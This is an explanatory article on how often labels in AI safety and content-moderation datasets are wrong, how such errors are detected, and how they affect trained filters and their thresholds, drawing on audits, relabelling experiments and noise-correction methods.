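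The new system used several thousand human labels to train a large "teacher" model. The teacher then labelled millions of likely offensive or borderline examples, along with ordinary traffic. A small "student" model trained only on the teacher's labels. In a live experiment, the student reduced offensive ads by more than 80% compared with the earlier classifier, at the same false alarm rate. The system also had a new architecture and a better method of finding offensive examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the machine labels.

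A third model judged the results of the live experiment. Kumar and colleagues compared its judgments with those of experts on difficult cases. When the model and the experts disagreed, a panel of policy experts sided with the model more often than with the original experts. This is direct evidence that a model can label better than individual experts, although Kumar and colleagues don't say how often the panel sided with the model.

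The judge had a different architecture from the teacher to keep them from making the same errors, but both started from Gemini models and may still share errors from pretraining. In a separate test with human labels, the student's AUPRC was more than double the earlier classifier's, which supports the main result.

More consistent labels are an advantage only if the remaining errors don't all fall on the same content. Suppose crowd workers mislabel 20% of posts at random, while a model mislabels 2%, all of which contain a new coded slur. With enough labels, a filter can learn to catch the slur from the crowd's labels but not from the model's. However, the crowd workers may also miss the slur, in which case the model's labels are better.

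### Labels that people still need to provide

People need to check some of the items on which the machines agree. In the hate speech example, a random sample of 100 texts with matching labels would contain about five mislabeled texts, nearly all of them news reports that quote slurs. A reviewer who saw them could correct the policy or the instructions, and so fix all 500. Reviewing only the disagreements would never reveal the problem. But if the misunderstanding affected just 0.1% of texts, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 to expect to see it once.

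People also have to decide what an unclear policy should mean. Majumdar and colleagues examined posts that two models had labelled differently, and two of the researchers judged which decision was better. The two researchers agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.27. A third model could settle each case, but its choice would amount to a policy decision that nobody had made deliberately.

Finally, people need to label a sample of the traffic the filter will face, as Ovalle and colleagues advise for setting thresholds. It took such a sample to show that Shieldstral would flag a third of Bluesky's posts.

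## How often are safety labels wrong, and can the errors be found?

Published estimates of the label error rate in safety datasets range from about 2% to more than 20%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers measured the rate. Counting the errors requires a correct label for every item. Nobody has that for a large dataset, so each estimate relies on a substitute, such as an algorithm, a stronger model or a few people rereading a sample.

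### What audits have found

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) checked 11 datasets with an algorithm that flags a label when similar texts mostly have the opposite one. Seven of the datasets contain the same collection of about two million online comments, called Civil Comments, each labeled for a different trait, such as toxicity or insult. The algorithm flagged 6.16% of labels on average, ranging from 2.2% for obscenity in Civil Comments to 15.1% for a dataset from Anthropic.

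Zhu and colleagues then corrected the flagged labels and compared classifiers trained on the original and cleaned versions. The table shows results for BERT on test items whose original labels matched the cleaned ones. The scores are F1 for Civil Comments and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Labels flagged | Score, original labels | Score, cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 4.8% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
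| Civil Comments, threats | 4.0% | 37.6% | 51.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Anthropic, red-team conversations | 12.4% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 15.1% | 48.0% | 63.2% |

The algorithm flagged 6.16% of the labels, but people checked only some of these, so some of the flagged labels may be correct. The test also favours the cleaned labels, because the same algorithm helped to choose the test items. Better evidence comes from 2,000 comments, half of them flagged, for which people relabelled the disputed items. On these, cleaning raised BERT's F1 for toxicity from 47.3% to 53.9%, so many of the corrections were probably right.

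The two highest rates come partly from how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, crowdworkers marked the less harmful conversation in each pair. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs and labelled one conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", even when both were harmful. BERT learned nothing useful from these labels and reached only 48% accuracy. When they kept the pairs together, the algorithm flagged only 5.4%. They also cut the red-team conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation, so a polite opening question could be labelled "harmful".

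Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had preferred in the same harmlessness data. The model declined the harmful request or explained what was wrong with it in only 11.8% of them. In another 44.5%, it gave no usable answer, for example by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

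A crowdworker who correctly picks the better of two harmful replies produces a label that becomes wrong only when someone later reads "less harmful" as "harmless". That reading would mislabel 43.7% of the preferred conversations, or about 22% of a dataset with equal numbers of preferred and rejected ones. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm flagged 15.1%, so it probably missed many of these errors. The comparison is rough because the two teams may use different thresholds for harm, and Chehbouni and colleagues read each conversation only once.

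In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) report a higher rate for ordinary yes-or-no labels. They collected existing datasets on toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, then had a "teacher" model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label every item again. Its labels differed from the originals for 20.9% of the 48,218 text items. The teacher passed 9,738 items originally labelled "failed" and failed only 341 originally labelled "passed". Its labels also differed for 20.3% of the 17,004 images, but the developers kept every original "failed" label on images, so they changed at most 8% of the image labels.

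There is little evidence that the teacher was right. Avinash and colleagues had noticed that many of the original labels seemed to depend on keywords, regardless of context. They repeatedly checked samples of the teacher's changes, but don't report how often they agreed. Labels based on keywords would explain why 97% of the text changes went from "failed" to "passed", but so would a teacher that is more lenient than the original policies. People could test these explanations by labelling a random sample of the disputed items without seeing either label. The filter's test scores can't show which is right, because the teacher relabelled the test items too.

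### Why labels go wrong

Vague instructions are a common cause of wrong labels. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that imprecise instructions forced labellers to rely on their own judgment, which made the labels inconsistent. They held regular sessions to review borderline items and disagreements between labellers and auditors, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. Anthropic instead deliberately left harm undefined when collecting its harmlessness data, to get more varied conversations. Crowdworkers' questions ranged from violent crimes to what the model would write in alphabet soup.

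Labellers also make mistakes when they don't see or consider the context. "I'll be there at six" could be a threat or a dinner plan, depending on the previous message. Avinash and colleagues cite controlled studies in which ignoring context led to wrong labels on about 5% of posts.

Some labellers are tired or careless. For the Google project described in *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 people to label conversations and discarded the work of 19. Some of the 19 had worked suspiciously fast, and some had given every conversation the same label. Checks for speed and repeated labels catch extreme cases, but a careful labeller who tires after several hours is harder to spot.

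A correct label can also become wrong when the policy changes. If a company decides to allow violent fiction, all its old "harmful" labels on violent fiction become wrong, which is systematic noise. Combining datasets can have the same effect. Avinash and colleagues converted labels written under several definitions to four categories of their own, so some of the labels that the teacher rejected may have been correct under their original definitions.

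### Disagreement that more labelling won't remove

Labellers' backgrounds and opinions also affect their labels. Most projects have three to five people label each item, too few to distinguish a mistake from a minority view. Aroyo and colleagues had all their labellers judge the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, which left 104 usable labels per conversation. They recruited labellers from different age and ethnic groups, all living in the United States. A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation.

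Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compared expert labels with crowd labels in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. These figures give a Cohen's kappa of 0.32. The disagreement rate would differ in ordinary traffic, because the project chose conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot, and the experts had labelled half of them unsafe.

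Better instructions could remove some of this disagreement. In one conversation, a user talked happily about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July. The expert labelled it unsafe under a rule against discussing regulated goods, which an ordinary reader is unlikely to guess. Of the five types of violation, the crowd agreed least with the experts on company-specific guidelines, where the correlation between their labels was 0.39, compared with 0.70 on political content.

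Other disagreements seem to reflect real differences of opinion. When a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny" and the chatbot asked why they wanted to know, 70 of 104 people labelled the conversation safe, but the expert labelled it unsafe. If a project drew three people at random from a large population with the same split, the majority would call the conversation unsafe about 25% of the time. With five people, that falls to about 20%. Adding people makes the majority more predictable, but about a third of people would still disagree with it.

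In another conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Among Black labellers, 71% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of Latine, 59% of Asian and 44% of White labellers. Each group had only 21 to 25 people, and Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a difference. Across all the conversations, the groups' agreement with the experts differed little, and nearly all the confidence intervals overlapped. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people disagree than that their ethnic group predicts their views.

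Unless the company writes a rule that settles such cases, relabelling only measures the split more precisely.

### How software finds suspect labels

Rereading a whole dataset is expensive. Zhu and colleagues estimate the cost of ten labels per comment for Civil Comments at roughly two million dollars. Automatic methods reduce the work by picking out labels that don't fit the rest of the data.

Confident learning, developed by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, compares each label with a classifier's score. The classifier must not have trained on the item it scores, since it might have memorised a wrong label. The usual solution is to divide the data into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others.

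The method then sets a separate cut-off for each class, equal to the average score of the items with that label. If items labelled harmful average 0.7, an item labelled harmless that scores at least 0.7 counts as probably harmful. If items labelled harmless average 0.05, an item labelled harmful that scores 0.05 or less counts as probably harmless. Averages help when harm is rare and the classifier seldom gives high scores, because a fixed cut-off of 0.9 might then find almost none of the harmful items labelled harmless. The method uses the counts to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong and flags about that many, starting with those that conflict most with their scores.

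Neighbour-based checks look for wrong labels without training a classifier. Zhu and colleagues' version uses a pretrained model to turn each text into an embedding, then finds its neighbours, the texts with the most similar embeddings. A harmless label scores 0.24 out of 1 if eight of the text's ten neighbours are labelled harmful, and 0.99 if nine of the ten are labelled harmless. The algorithm sorts the labels in each class by this score and flags the lowest.

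The algorithm decides how many labels to flag by estimating the error rate from how often neighbours disagree. If neighbours always belong to the same true class and every label has the same chance η of being wrong, two neighbours have different labels with probability 2η(1 − η), because exactly one of the two labels must be wrong. For example, η is 10% when 18% of neighbouring pairs disagree. When the error rate differs between classes, pairs don't provide enough information, so the algorithm also counts label patterns in groups of three neighbours.

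The assumption that neighbours belong to the same class often fails for safety data. For example, HaloGuard's pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless requests may have similar embeddings, so the check could flag correct labels on both. The estimated error rates can also be implausible. The algorithm estimated that 29.7% of harmless comments were labelled toxic, which would mean that at least 29.7% of all comments were labelled toxic. But Zhu and colleagues put the ratio of harmless to harmful labels in Civil Comments at about ten to one, so the estimate is far too high unless it came from a more balanced subset.

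**Split-half relabelling** is OpenAI's method, and it adds a human check. Markov and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Divide the training data into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Use each model to score the half it didn't train on.
3. Flag every item whose label disagrees with the model's prediction.
4. Have people audit a random sample of the flagged items.
5. If more than 30% of the sample is mislabelled, have people label all the flagged items again.

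The audit is needed because the model may be wrong when it disagrees with a label. The 30% rule also keeps relabelling efficient. If 30% of the flagged labels are wrong, people find one error for every 3.3 items they relabel. If 5% of all labels are wrong and people relabel at random, they find one for every 20. Markov and colleagues don't report how many errors the method found or the overall error rate of OpenAI's data.

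### Errors that agree with each other

All these methods look for labels that conflict with the labels on similar items. That works for scattered errors, but it can miss systematic ones, because similar items are then mislabeled in the same way.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts containing a new coded slur, all of which should be labelled harmful. Dividing the data at random puts about 500 of them in each half. If the posts don't closely resemble anything else in the data, the result depends on how many of them are mislabelled.

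| Posts wrongly labelled harmless | What each half teaches its model | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The slur is harmful | The 100 wrong ones |
| 700 | The slur is harmless | The 300 correct ones |
| 1,000 | The slur is harmless | None |

In the middle row, a method that automatically replaces flagged labels would make the data worse, because all 1,000 posts would end up labelled harmless. OpenAI's audit would prevent this if the auditors knew the slur, since they would see that the flagged labels were correct. In the bottom row, the auditors would have no flagged labels to review. A neighbour-based check would also find no disagreement among these posts, so it would estimate their error rate as zero.

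Methods for finding label errors can catch a systematic error if the affected items resemble correctly labelled ones. For example, a pretrained model may represent a new slur much like older ones, so posts containing it score as harmful even though they were labelled harmless. This is less likely the more mislabelled posts there are, because a model trained on many of them learns to treat the slur as an exception.

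Finding other systematic errors takes information from outside the labels. Avinash and colleagues discovered the keyword problem by reading samples. A model trained on those labels would probably have learned the same keywords, so its predictions would have matched most of the labels. OpenAI's audits can also help. In each category, they covered ten items that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. The high-scoring items can reveal harm that the labellers missed, but only if the model gives that harm a high score.

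OpenAI also looked for the words behind its model's decisions. A program removed words from each flagged training example until the score fell below 0.8, which cut the average length from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments appeared to be unsafe, judging by other companies' filters and keyword lists. People reviewed the other 3% and found, for example, that full stops were raising some scores. This method can show when something harmless has been consistently labeled harmful, because the words responsible remain in the fragment, but it can't reveal a slur that the model has learned to ignore.

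### A third label for disputed items

Some recent guard models have a third label for items that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen team calls it "controversial" in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team noticed that changing the proportion of safe and unsafe training examples made a model more or less permissive, and used this effect to find borderline items.

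The team split the training data in half and trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some leaned towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe". Each model then labelled the half it wasn't trained on. If the two kinds of model disagreed about an item, the team labelled it "controversial".

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, assign their "borderline" label by asking one model repeatedly. GLM-5.1 labels each item from existing safety datasets, and if its label agrees with the original, the item keeps that label without further checks. If the labels disagree, GLM-5.1 labels the item three more times. If all three answers match, an expert reviews the proposed correction; otherwise the item becomes "borderline". These items make up 5.5% of the final 811,897 examples, but Liu and colleagues chose roughly that share when balancing the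 dataset, so it doesn't show how common ambiguity is.

Both labels depend on whether models are consistent, which may have little to do with whether people agree. If every model classifies the "scrawny" conversation as safe with high confidence, neither procedure will mark it as disputed, even though a third of people didn't call it safe.

A filter with three labels lets its user choose between two thresholds. Qwen3Guard's strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe. In Mozilla.ai's documentation, *qwen3 guard*, the three labels become scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, so moving a threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether a filter should block borderline items.

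The table compares the F1 scores of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model on four sets of prompts when trained with and without the third label.

| Test set | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 87.7% | 88.5% | 84.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| ToxicChat | 71.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

The better mode beats the two-label model on every test set, but which mode is better depends on the policy used to label that set. The Qwen team attributes the pattern to stricter labelling in Aegis and more permissive labelling in OpenAI's set and ToxicChat. Much of the apparent error on these tests is therefore a difference in policy.

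Choosing the wrong mode can greatly lower a model's F1 score. On a multilingual test of harmful prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 in 30 less widely covered languages was 83.9% in strict mode and 43.9% in loose mode. The Qwen team's headline averages use whichever mode scored higher on each test. For English prompts, this gives the same model an average of 90.0%. Using either mode throughout gives about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an older guard model.

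## What does a wrong label do to the trained filter, and can training correct for it?

A filter's score estimates how often labellers mark a kind of item as harmful. If labellers make errors at a steady rate, the errors change the score predictably.

### How errors change the score

Suppose that a share q of some kind of item is harmful. Labellers mark a share a of harmful items as harmless, and a share b of harmless items as harmful. The "harmful" labels then consist of q(1 − a) correct ones and (1 − q)b wrong ones. Adding these gives the score that the filter learns in place of q:

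learnt score = (1 − a − b)q + b

With a = 30% and b = 2%, a kind that is always harmful scores 0.70 and a plainly harmless kind scores 0.02. A kind that is harmful half the time scores 0.36. A filter that should block whatever is more likely harmful than not therefore needs a threshold of 0.36. In general, the cut at one half moves to

(1 + b − a)/2

If the developer leaves the threshold at 0.5, the filter blocks only kinds that are harmful more than 71% of the time.

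As long as a + b is below 1, a higher q still means a higher score, so with enough data the errors don't change how the filter ranks items. A developer can then correct for the errors by choosing the threshold on a correctly labelled sample, without knowing a or b.

When a and b are equal, as with random noise, the cut stays at 0.5, but other thresholds still give wrong results. If noise flips 10% of labels at random, all scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9, so a filter with a threshold of 0.95 would block nothing, and one with a threshold just under 0.1 would block everything.

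When harm is rare, b, the share of harmless items labeled harmful, matters most, because even a small b can make half of the "harmful" labels wrong. If 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, all 100 are labeled correctly (a = 0), and b is 1%, then 99 of the 199 "harmful" labels are wrong. A filter trained on all 10,000 items is barely affected, since plainly harmless items still score only 0.01.

But developers often balance the classes before training. If they keep the 199 items labelled harmful and draw another 199 at random from the rest, the training set has 298 harmless items, 99 of them labelled "harmful". Balancing has raised the error rate among harmless items from 1% to 33%, so a plainly harmless item now scores 0.33.

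### A floor under the miss rate

The formula assumes that labellers are equally likely to mislabel every kind of harmful item. Suppose instead that insults in a new slang make up a share s of all harmful items, and that labellers mark every one of them as harmless. If the slang doesn't resemble other harmful content, the filter learns to let it through. Its miss rate is then

m = s + (1 − s)m₀

where m₀ is the miss rate on all other harm. Take s = 8%. If more labels of the same sort cut m₀ from 20% to 2%, m falls from 26% to 10%. However many labels the developer adds, m stays above 8%.

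A lower threshold helps only if labellers sometimes mark the slang as harmful. If they do so one time in five, the filter scores it about 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 would block it but cause more false alarms. If they never do, the filter scores it close to zero, and no useful threshold will block it. The corrected threshold above is still too high, because a is only 8% averaged over all harmful items, which lowers the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.46.

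The dependable remedy is to get labels from people who understand the slang.

### An experiment with 2,818 rows

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026), Khan and Misri of Intel measured how the number of labels and the errors in them affect Laya, a small classifier with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a text and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and returns a probability for each option.

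A language model wrote and labelled all 2,818 training rows and 1,065 test items. The same model then labelled each text again without being shown the first label, and the researchers kept only the texts that got the same label both times. For comparison, they trained a much simpler classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and short strings of characters.

| Training rows | Laya's accuracy | Simple classifier's accuracy |
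|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | – |
| 143 | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| 281 | 74.6% | 61.8% |
| 564 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 987 | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,108 | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 85.9% |

Training on the smallest set, which has about four rows per answer option, produced 28% of the total improvement. Pretraining gave Laya a lead of about 21 points at that size, but with all the rows the two classifiers were too close to separate. Small changes in the table mean little, because two runs on 564 rows differed by 2.3 points.

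The number of rows needed also varied widely by task. Laya needed 5 rows to come within five points of its final accuracy on judging sentiment, and about 400 on sorting messages into twelve topics.

Khan and Misri then corrupted labels in the full training set in two ways. For random noise, they replaced a label with any of the other options. For confusable-pair noise, they always replaced it with the wrong option that versions of Laya trained on clean labels ranked highest. For example, they labeled questions about logging in as questions about passwords. They left the test labels unchanged.

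| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Change in points | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | 93.5% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 | 82.1% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 | 71.2% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 | 53.8% |
| 20%, confusable pairs | 79.4% | −7.4 | 72.2% |

Random noise at 10% caused no detectable loss, though a loss of up to 1.7 points is within the margin of error. Confusable-pair noise caused more than twice as much loss as random noise at the same rate. On a question with twelve options, 20% random noise leaves 80% of the labels on the correct option and puts about 2% on each wrong one, while confusable-pair noise puts the whole 20% on a single wrong option.

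When a filter sorts items into harmful and harmless, each item has only one possible wrong label, so random errors can't spread across several. Laya's results with random noise may therefore understate the damage to such a filter. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three language models on classifying reviews as positive or negative. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.7 points. Flipping 40% lowered it by 9 points for Llama-2, 16 for GPT-2 and 37 for Qwen2, which fell to 58%, not far above chance. Llama-2 did slightly better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, so single results in this experiment aren't very reliable.

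Label errors also did more damage in a smaller set. Random noise of 20% lowered Laya's score by 5.6 points with half the rows, compared with 3.4 points with the full set. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% random noise was as useful as about 1,100 clean rows. The theoretical factor 1/(1 − 2η)² gives about 1,010, which is close given that the factor applies to two labels. With confusable-pair noise, the full set was only as useful as about 455 clean rows.

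### Why lower confidence matters

Laya's average confidence (the probability it gave to the option it chose) fell much faster than its accuracy. The formula for the learnt score explains most of this. If 20% of labels are wrong, an answer that is correct 93.5% of the time matches the label only about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 84% when 10% of labels are wrong and 56% when 40% are, and all three figures are within four points of the average confidence Khan and Misri measured. Part of the fall comes from a later training step that adjusts Laya's confidence using a tenth of the rows, which also had wrong labels.

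For a filter with a fixed threshold, such a fall means more misses. Suppose a filter blocks anything above 0.8 and, when trained on correct labels, gives a clear threat a score of 0.95. With 20% random noise, the same threat scores 0.77 and gets through. A benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 would show no change. A team that retrains its filter on noisier labels therefore has to choose the threshold again, even if accuracy looks the same.

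The exact figures from Laya may not carry over to safety filters. None of the tasks was a safety task, all the text was synthetic, and the test items came from the same generator as the training rows. Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once. They also used the test items to find the most confusable options, which may exaggerate the harm from confusable-pair noise.

Real errors probably fall somewhere between random noise and noise that only swaps confusable pairs. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on questions with named options, it chose the confusable option. At a 3.5% error rate, Khan and Misri estimate a loss of 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they all involve confusable pairs.

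### Errors that people and models actually make

Experiments with realistic errors give mixed results. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained classifiers to flag answers that a set of source documents doesn't support. As with safety filtering, people find this task hard and often disagree. They made some noisy training sets by replacing final labels with those of annotators who had disagreed, and another by using a language model's labels. For comparison, they also flipped labels at random. The noise rate was 15% in every set.

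| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |
| One or more dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Language model's labels | 0.643 | 70.1% |

All four kinds of noise lowered F1 by about the same amount, and Chen and colleagues report no significant difference between random and realistic noise. Random noise did not lower accuracy, but the realistic kinds lowered it by 2.6 to 4.3 points. Earlier work they cite found a clearer difference, with BERT robust to random errors but not to realistic ones.

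Label noise barely affected a language model that was given three labelled examples in its prompt instead of being trained. Its F1 was between 0.685 and 0.692 with noisy labels, compared with 0.692 with clean ones. A wrong example in a prompt can mislead the model, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that adding noisy synthetic data made their filter worse. They had a language model write twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained. They labelled some by what the prompt had asked for, so a text counted as harmful if the model had been told to write something harmful. For others, the prompt contained several harmful or several safe examples, and they gave the new text the same label as those examples.

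Earlier studies had found such noisy data helpful, but many of them started with only a handful of labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that noise matters more once a team already has a large, accurate set, but they didn't test that explanation. They also give no figures for the loss.

Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples made from templates raised the filter's average AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, so synthetic text itself wasn't the problem. The templates paired insults aimed at groups of people with the same insults aimed at objects, such as a black blanket, so the correct label was clear from how each example was built.

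Errors made before examples are labeled may do less damage than wrong labels. *Less is Enough* (2026) describes a method that looks inside a language model for features related to toxicity, then writes training examples for the features that existing data lacks. Another model decides which features are relevant. Randomly flipping 20% of those decisions lowered the final classifier's AUPRC by at most about four points. The flips changed which examples the method wrote, but not whether an example was labeled toxic.

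### Memorising wrong labels

So far, we have assumed that the filter gives every item of the same kind the same score. But a large network can also memorize individual items, including those with wrong labels.

The training penalty makes a network tend to fit wrong labels. Suppose a network has learned the general pattern and gives harmless items a score of 0.02. A harmless item then has a penalty of 0.02 if it is labelled correctly and 3.9 if it is mislabelled as harmful. If one label in 100 is wrong, it accounts for about two thirds of the total penalty, so further training will mostly go into fitting that label.

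Networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a study of BERT in which the model first fit the data, then settled, and finally memorised the noisy labels.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, found something similar when they trained a model on maths problems by rewarding answers that matched a reference answer. Half of the reference answers were wrong. Judged by the true answers, the model at first improved about as fast on the mislabelled problems as on the others, but later it fell behind on them. A wrong reference answer did more harm if the model was likely to produce it, because the model was then rewarded for it.

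A small filter can also memorise wrong labels if the labelled set is small enough. A linear filter on embeddings with 768 numbers can usually reproduce any labels on 300 items exactly, unless training penalises large weights. Fitting wrong labels can shift the boundary to fit individual items, and an attacker may then need only a small change in wording to cross it.

Limiting how much of a large model can change also helps. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites evidence that training a small number of added parameters resists noise of 20% to 60% better than training the whole model.

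### Stopping early

The simplest defence is to stop training before the filter starts to memorise wrong labels. A developer checks the filter regularly on labelled items kept out of training, and stops when the results no longer improve.

Early stopping works best against scattered errors. If labellers consistently mark a slang term as harmless, the filter learns that early, as it does other common patterns. Stopping early can also keep the filter from learning a rare kind of harm that was labelled correctly, because a network may learn a few unusual examples late, much as it does scattered errors.

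The method also needs enough held-out labels to show when to stop training. With 50, the accuracy estimate for a filter that is 90% accurate has a standard error of about four points, which is too large to distinguish one stage of training from the next. When Mozes and colleagues trained text filters on 80 examples, they used another 500 to choose the stopping point.

Yang and colleagues instead used the early phase to replace labels. If the model gave the same answer to a problem more and more often, and that answer stayed its most common one, they made it the new label. When half of the original labels had already been swapped for answers the model was unlikely to give, this method raised the average score on six maths tests from 36.1% to 44.9%. For a safety filter, the same procedure could also overwrite correct labels on harm that the filter doesn't recognise.

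### Correcting the penalty

If a developer knows the error rates a and b, training can correct for them on average. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives two ways to do this. Both assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and that a + b is below 1.

One correction is to weight the two kinds of label differently during training. With a = 30% and b = 2%, a "harmless" label is less reliable than a "harmful" one, because many harmful items have been marked harmless. Mistakes on items labelled harmful should therefore have a weight of 0.64, and mistakes on items labelled harmless a weight of 0.36. This has the same effect as moving the threshold to 0.36.

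The other way is to replace the usual penalty with an unbiased one. Write L₁ for the penalty an item would have if it were harmful and L₀ for the penalty if it were harmless. The corrected penalties are:

- for items labelled harmful, [(1 − b)L₁ − aL₀] / (1 − a − b)
- for items labelled harmless, [(1 − a)L₀ − bL₁] / (1 − a − b)

With the same a and b, these come to 1.44L₁ − 0.44L₀ and 1.03L₀ − 0.03L₁. Labellers mark a truly harmful item as harmful 70% of the time and as harmless 30%. Averaging the two expressions with those weights cancels the L₀ terms and leaves exactly L₁, the penalty the item would have had with a correct label. For a harmless item, the average is L₀ for the same reason. With enough data, training on the noisy labels with these penalties therefore leads to the same filter as training on correct ones.

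On one artificial dataset, the methods of Natarajan and colleagues achieved over 88% accuracy even with 40% of the labels corrupted.

The correction holds only on average, which is a problem when there are few labels. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected penalty can be negative. In the example, the penalty is about −3 when the filter gives an item labelled harmful a score of 0.999, and it keeps falling without limit as the score approaches 1. Minimising the penalty therefore pushes a network that can memorise its training set towards certainty about each label, including the wrong ones. The proof by Natarajan and colleagues avoids this by assuming a bounded penalty, but binary cross-entropy is bounded only if the developer caps the scores.

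Dividing by 1 − a − b also magnifies chance variation, so the filter needs more labels, as it does with random noise. Here it needs roughly 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many, or about 2.2 times as many when a = 30% and b = 2%.

### Finding the error rates

Developers rarely know the mislabeling rates a and b. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck for most corrections and proposes a penalty that doesn't require either rate.

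The formula for the learnt score gives a way to estimate the error rates a and b. An item that is certainly harmless has q = 0 and a score of b, so the lowest score in the data is an estimate of b. An item that is certainly harmful has a score of 1 − a, so subtracting the highest score from 1 gives an estimate of a. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) uses this kind of estimate. It works only if the data include some items of each kind.

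With few labels, the lowest score is often too low by chance. Suppose a dataset has 20 kinds of harmless content with 20 labelled items each, and labellers mark harmless items as harmful 5% of the time (b = 5%). Each kind has a 36% chance of containing no wrong labels. At least one of the 20 kinds almost certainly has none, so a filter that learns each kind separately will have a lowest score of about 0. The developer would then conclude that labellers never mark harmless items as harmful.

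Experts can instead recheck a sample. If they review 100 harmful items and find 30 marked harmless, a is probably between 21% and 39%. That is accurate enough to show that the threshold should be well below 0.5, but not to set it precisely.

Error rates from one project may not apply to another. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) used language models to mark names and other terms in text. Most errors on one dataset were missed terms, while on another the mix of errors changed substantially with the wording of the prompt. A team that rewrites its labelling prompt would have to measure a and b again.

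### Holding the miss rate fixed

Some filters must keep the miss rate below a limit, regardless of how many false alarms result. Neyman-Pearson methods are designed for this. The developer sets aside some harmful items, trains the filter on the rest of the data, and uses it to score the items set aside. The developer then sets the threshold low enough that the filter catches nearly all of those items.

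To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the developer needs at least 59 harmful items for this step. If the true miss rate were above 5%, the chance of catching all 59 would be below 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. With exactly 59 items, the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. With 93, the developer can let one item fall below the threshold.

A filter can stay within its limit on misses despite some wrong labels, but it may raise more false alarms. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 15% of the items labelled harmful are really harmless. These mislabelled items have low scores, so the method lowers the threshold to catch them. The true miss rate drops to 0.6%, well under the 5% limit, while the false alarm rate rises from 36% to 70%.

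This gets much worse when harmful content is rare. In the set of 10,000 items with 199 "harmful" labels, a filter that catches 95% of the items labelled harmful can let through only about ten of them. Even if all ten are mislabelled, the filter still blocks about 89 of the 99 mislabelled items. Since these are a random sample of harmless content, it would block about 90% of all harmless content.

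A single wrong label can do a lot of damage in a small set. If one of the 59 items is an ordinary harmless text, it will probably have the lowest score and set the threshold. On average, the filter would then block about half of all harmless content.

Yao and colleagues correct the threshold for label noise, but the developer must supply error rates that are no higher than the real ones. Even an unbiased estimate will often be too high by chance, and the method then raises the threshold too far and lets too much harm through.

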